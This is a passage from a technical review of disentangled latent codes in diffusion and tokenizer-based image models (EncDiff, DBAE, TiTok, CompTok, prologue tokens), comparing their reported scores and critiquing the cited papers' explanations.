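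EncDiff, from *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024), gets much higher scores with no penalty on the code. It encodes an image as 20 numbers. A separate small network turns each number into a vector of 32 values, called a concept token. The denoiser receives the concept tokens through cross-attention, the mechanism text-to-image models use for words. At each place in the image, it computes a weight for every token and adds up the weighted tokens.

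On 3D Shapes, EncDiff had a DCI score of 0.969, compared with 0.611 for FactorVAE. On MPI3D, a dataset of objects photographed in a controlled setting, the scores were 0.685 and 0.240. On Cars3D, EncDiff had a better DCI score than FactorVAE (0.279 compared with 0.161) but a worse score on the FactorVAE metric (0.773 compared with 0.906). Yang and colleagues consider Cars3D unreliable because its labels omit factors such as colour.

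They then changed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of EncDiff, on 3D Shapes | DCI |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.969 ± 0.030 |
| Encoder outputs each concept token directly | 0.900 ± 0.045 |
| Tokens rescale channels, no cross-attention | 0.637 ± 0.068 |
| Cross-attention, no diffusion | 0.178 ± 0.050 |

Yang and colleagues credit cross-attention and an information bottleneck in diffusion for the disentanglement. They argue that the noise limits information by a different amount at each step, and that this limit passes to the concept tokens. The argument is weak, because noise limits the information in the noisy state, whereas the loss doesn't penalise information in the code. Their test of four noise schedules adds little support, since all four gave DCI scores between 0.92 and 0.97.

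EncDiff's privileged axes are a more likely contributor. In a Diffusion Autoencoder, linear layers read the whole code, so their weights can undo any rotation of it. In EncDiff, each number first passes through its own nonlinear network. If the encoder rotated the code, each network would receive a mixture of factors that, in general, no change to its weights could separate. The version without cross-attention still has these separate networks, which may be why it scores as high as 0.637.

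Inserting a fixed random rotation between the encoder and the separate networks could test whether the networks cause the alignment. If they do, the aligned coordinates should appear after the rotation and not before it, because the encoder could learn to compensate.

Separate networks are not enough, because the version without diffusion also has them and scores only 0.178. That version builds the picture in one pass from a learned constant, so all information about a particular picture has to come through the code. As with DBAE, this didn't produce alignment. But Yang and colleagues also removed half of the U-Net and its skip connections and switched to a squared-error loss, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of diffusion.

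### How the decoder changes the code

Premkumar compared a VAE with a diffusion autoencoder on handwritten digits, using the same encoder architecture and a code of only two numbers. The VAE's codes formed distinct clusters for the digits, while the diffusion autoencoder's clusters overlapped more. Premkumar argues that a diffusion decoder can use fine detail that a VAE's decoder averages away, so the encoder has to fit this detail into the code along with the digit's identity. Much of the detail is similar across digits, which makes the clusters overlap.

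The two-pixel images show how large this effect can be. Suppose the code can carry one nat of information, about either brightness or contrast.

| Decoder | Loss saved by a nat about brightness, relative to contrast |
|---|---|
| VAE decoder with a fixed noise variance | 19 times as much |
| Diffusion, unweighted loss of Ho and colleagues | About twice as much |
| Diffusion, full likelihood bound | The same |

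In a VAE with a decoder noise variance of 0.05, a nat of information about brightness lowers the reconstruction loss by 16.4 nats, while a nat about contrast lowers it by 0.86. With an ideal diffusion decoder trained on the full likelihood bound, either one lowers the loss by exactly one nat, because the loss is the uncertainty that remains about the image once the code is known. This loss therefore doesn't favor coarse features. Ho and colleagues' loss puts less weight on low noise levels, which partly restores the advantage of coarse features. Preechakul and colleagues trained with that loss, which may be one reason their codes describe faces so well.

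The same calculation shows why a diffusion decoder might ignore its code. With the KL term at full weight, each nat of information in the code raises that term by one nat and lowers the reconstruction loss by one nat, so the code brings no net benefit. This extends to diffusion the argument Chen and colleagues made about powerful autoregressive decoders.

Premkumar's evidence for the difference is one scatter plot for each model, with no measure of separation. The two codes may also have carried different amounts of information. A stronger test would train both models so that their codes carry the same amount of information, then measure how well a classifier identifies the digits from each code. Premkumar does report that the diffusion autoencoder's clusters separated better as the code grew, which fits the explanation that detail and digit identity compete for space in the code.

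### Thirty-two tokens for a whole image

Ordinary tokenizers tie each token to a patch of the image. TiTok, a one-dimensional tokenizer, produces as few as 32 tokens with no spatial arrangement, so any token can carry information about the whole image. With 4,096 codebook entries, 32 tokens can hold at most 384 bits.

In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for positions in this sequence with a consistent meaning. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to sort ImageNet photographs into groups by attribute. For each position, they measured how much the average codebook vector differed between groups. Usually a few positions differed much more than the rest. They then tried every codebook entry at a single position to find the entry that changed the picture most. The attribute that changed generally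 matched the one they had linked to that position.

Copying a token from one image into the same position in another reliably transferred background blur, lighting and sharpness, even when the images had nothing else in common. For example, a token from any image with a blurred background could blur another image's background by the same amount. Copying a token transferred an animal's pose only sometimes.

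A position in TiTok's sequence therefore behaves somewhat like a coordinate of a disentangled VAE code, at least for overall appearance. Unlike Stable Diffusion's latent grid, TiTok's code is small and global. It is also the decoder's only source of information about the image.

To test compression, Lao Beyer and colleagues used tokenizers to generate images without training a generative model. They started from the tokens of a real photograph and adjusted them step by step to raise the CLIP score for a prompt.

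| Tokenizer | Maximum bits per image | FID of 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, 4,096 entries | 384 | 15.1 |
| 64 tokens, 4,096 entries | 768 | 16.3 |
| 64 tokens, 8,192 entries | 832 | 18.6 |
| 128 tokens, 8,192 entries | 1,664 | 22.3 |
| 32 continuous tokens | No fixed limit | 33.2 |

Image quality worsened as the limit rose, but the encoders and decoders also differed in size. The continuous tokens got a higher CLIP score than the 32 discrete ones (0.46 versus 0.39) but produced worse images. The adjustment probably exploited weaknesses in CLIP, which is harder when every token must match a codebook entry. The discrete codebook may therefore help for reasons other than compression. This test also measures generation, not copying, so it doesn't show that compression gave the positions their meanings.

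CompTok trains for such edits directly. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, combine continuous one-dimensional tokens with a diffusion decoder. During training, they do the following:

1. Swap some tokens between two images and decode the mixture.
2. Train a recognition network to recover the mixed tokens from the resulting picture.
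3. Penalise unrealistic pictures, since no real photograph exists to compare the mixture with.

The second step discourages the decoder from ignoring any token. Zhao and colleagues report that swapping CompTok's tokens makes high-level changes to images. Since the loss rewards successful swaps, this isn't evidence that a short code alone makes tokens swappable. A token could also pass the recognition test while controlling a recognisable mixture of attributes.

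### Global tokens for an autoregressive model

An ordinary autoregressive model starts generating an image without a description of the whole picture. *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) supplies one by adding 16 tokens in front of the usual 256. During training, an encoder computes these prologue tokens from real images. To generate an image, the model first produces the prologue and then the visual tokens. The image decoder receives only the visual tokens, which it turns into pixels.

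When the researchers kept the prologue fixed and drew new visual tokens, the pictures shared their viewpoint, composition, colours and general style. A linear classifier identified the ImageNet class from the 16 prologue tokens 35.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the first 16 tokens of a standard tokenizer. The prologue is therefore a global code, but it is not the only source of variation in the image, because the random draws for the visual tokens still determine the details. Fixing all 16 tokens together also doesn't show whether any single token has a consistent effect.

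Training penalizes the information in the prologue, because the autoregressive loss includes a term for predicting it, $H(z_p)$. The prologue can lower the loss on the visual tokens by at most the information the two share, $I(z_p;z_v)$. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prologue tokens stay informative because the total loss falls only if this shared information grows faster than $H(z_p)$. But shared information can never exceed $H(z_p)$, so a perfect autoregressive model would gain nothing from a prologue. The benefit must come from the imperfections of real models, which predict the visual tokens better when they have a summary first.

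Collapse is a risk here too, because the model may rely on neighbouring visual tokens and ignore the prologue. The researchers therefore hide all the visual tokens in the autoregressive model's input for half of the training examples. Chen and colleagues limited their decoder's access to neighbouring pixels for a similar reason.

### Properties restored and findings recovered

All of these models have a learned encoder and a code with fewer entries than the image. They differ in the other properties:

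| Added code | Limit or charge on rate | Sole path | Privileged axes | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Autoencoder | No | No | No | Directions for attributes, smooth interpolation |
| DBAE | No | Yes | No | The same, and an image determined by its code |
| DBAE + TC | No | Yes | Yes, unless the code is normally distributed | Some aligned coordinates |
| InfoDiffusion, best setting | No | No | No clear source | Some aligned coordinates |
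| EncDiff | No | No | Yes, from separate networks | Strong alignment on simple datasets |
| TiTok, 32 tokens | At most 384 bits | Yes | Yes, by position | Single-token edits of appearance |
| Prologue | At most 160 bits, and a charge | No | Yes, by position | A layout fixed in advance |

Strong alignment appears only in a model with privileged axes, and EncDiff has them without the diagonal posterior that VAEs rely on. InfoDiffusion is the main difficulty for this account, because its coordinates became somewhat more aligned with no obvious source of privileged axes.

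None of the continuous codes in the table is trained with a KL penalty on each image's code, so we can't tell from them whether the VAE's unused latents would return. To test this, one could add the penalty to EncDiff at several strengths and count the coordinates that stop affecting the image.

### The cost in image quality

A diffusion model can gain a compact code without producing worse images. Preechakul and colleagues compared their model with a plain diffusion model that had the same U-Net settings. With 100 sampling steps, the code improved the FID on three of four datasets, including from 12.03 to 10.59 on face photographs, but worsened it from 5.97 to 6.71 on horses. With 10 steps, it improved the FID on all four, because the code gives the denoiser a rough description of the final image. However, their model also needs a second diffusion model to generate new codes, which makes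 the comparison less equal.

When the code is the only path to the image, image quality depends more on that second model, which generates the codes. On face photographs, DBAE's FID was 11.25, worse than the 9.40 of a Diffusion Autoencoder in the same study. DBAE's images were slightly more realistic by one measure but less varied. When Kim and colleagues used codes from real photographs instead of generated ones, DBAE did better, with an FID of 1.77 compared with 2.84 for the Diffusion Autoencoder. Real codes make the task easier for both models, but the reversal suggests that DBAE's weakness is in generating codes, not in decoding them.

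The total-correlation penalty also worsened DBAE's FID on CelebA, from 11.8 to 13.4. For the autoregressive model, the prologue improved generation, lowering the FID without guidance from 21.01 to 10.75, while the FID of reconstructions rose only from 2.15 to 2.24. A version that left an existing tokenizer frozen kept its reconstructions unchanged and reached a generation FID of 11.04 without guidance.
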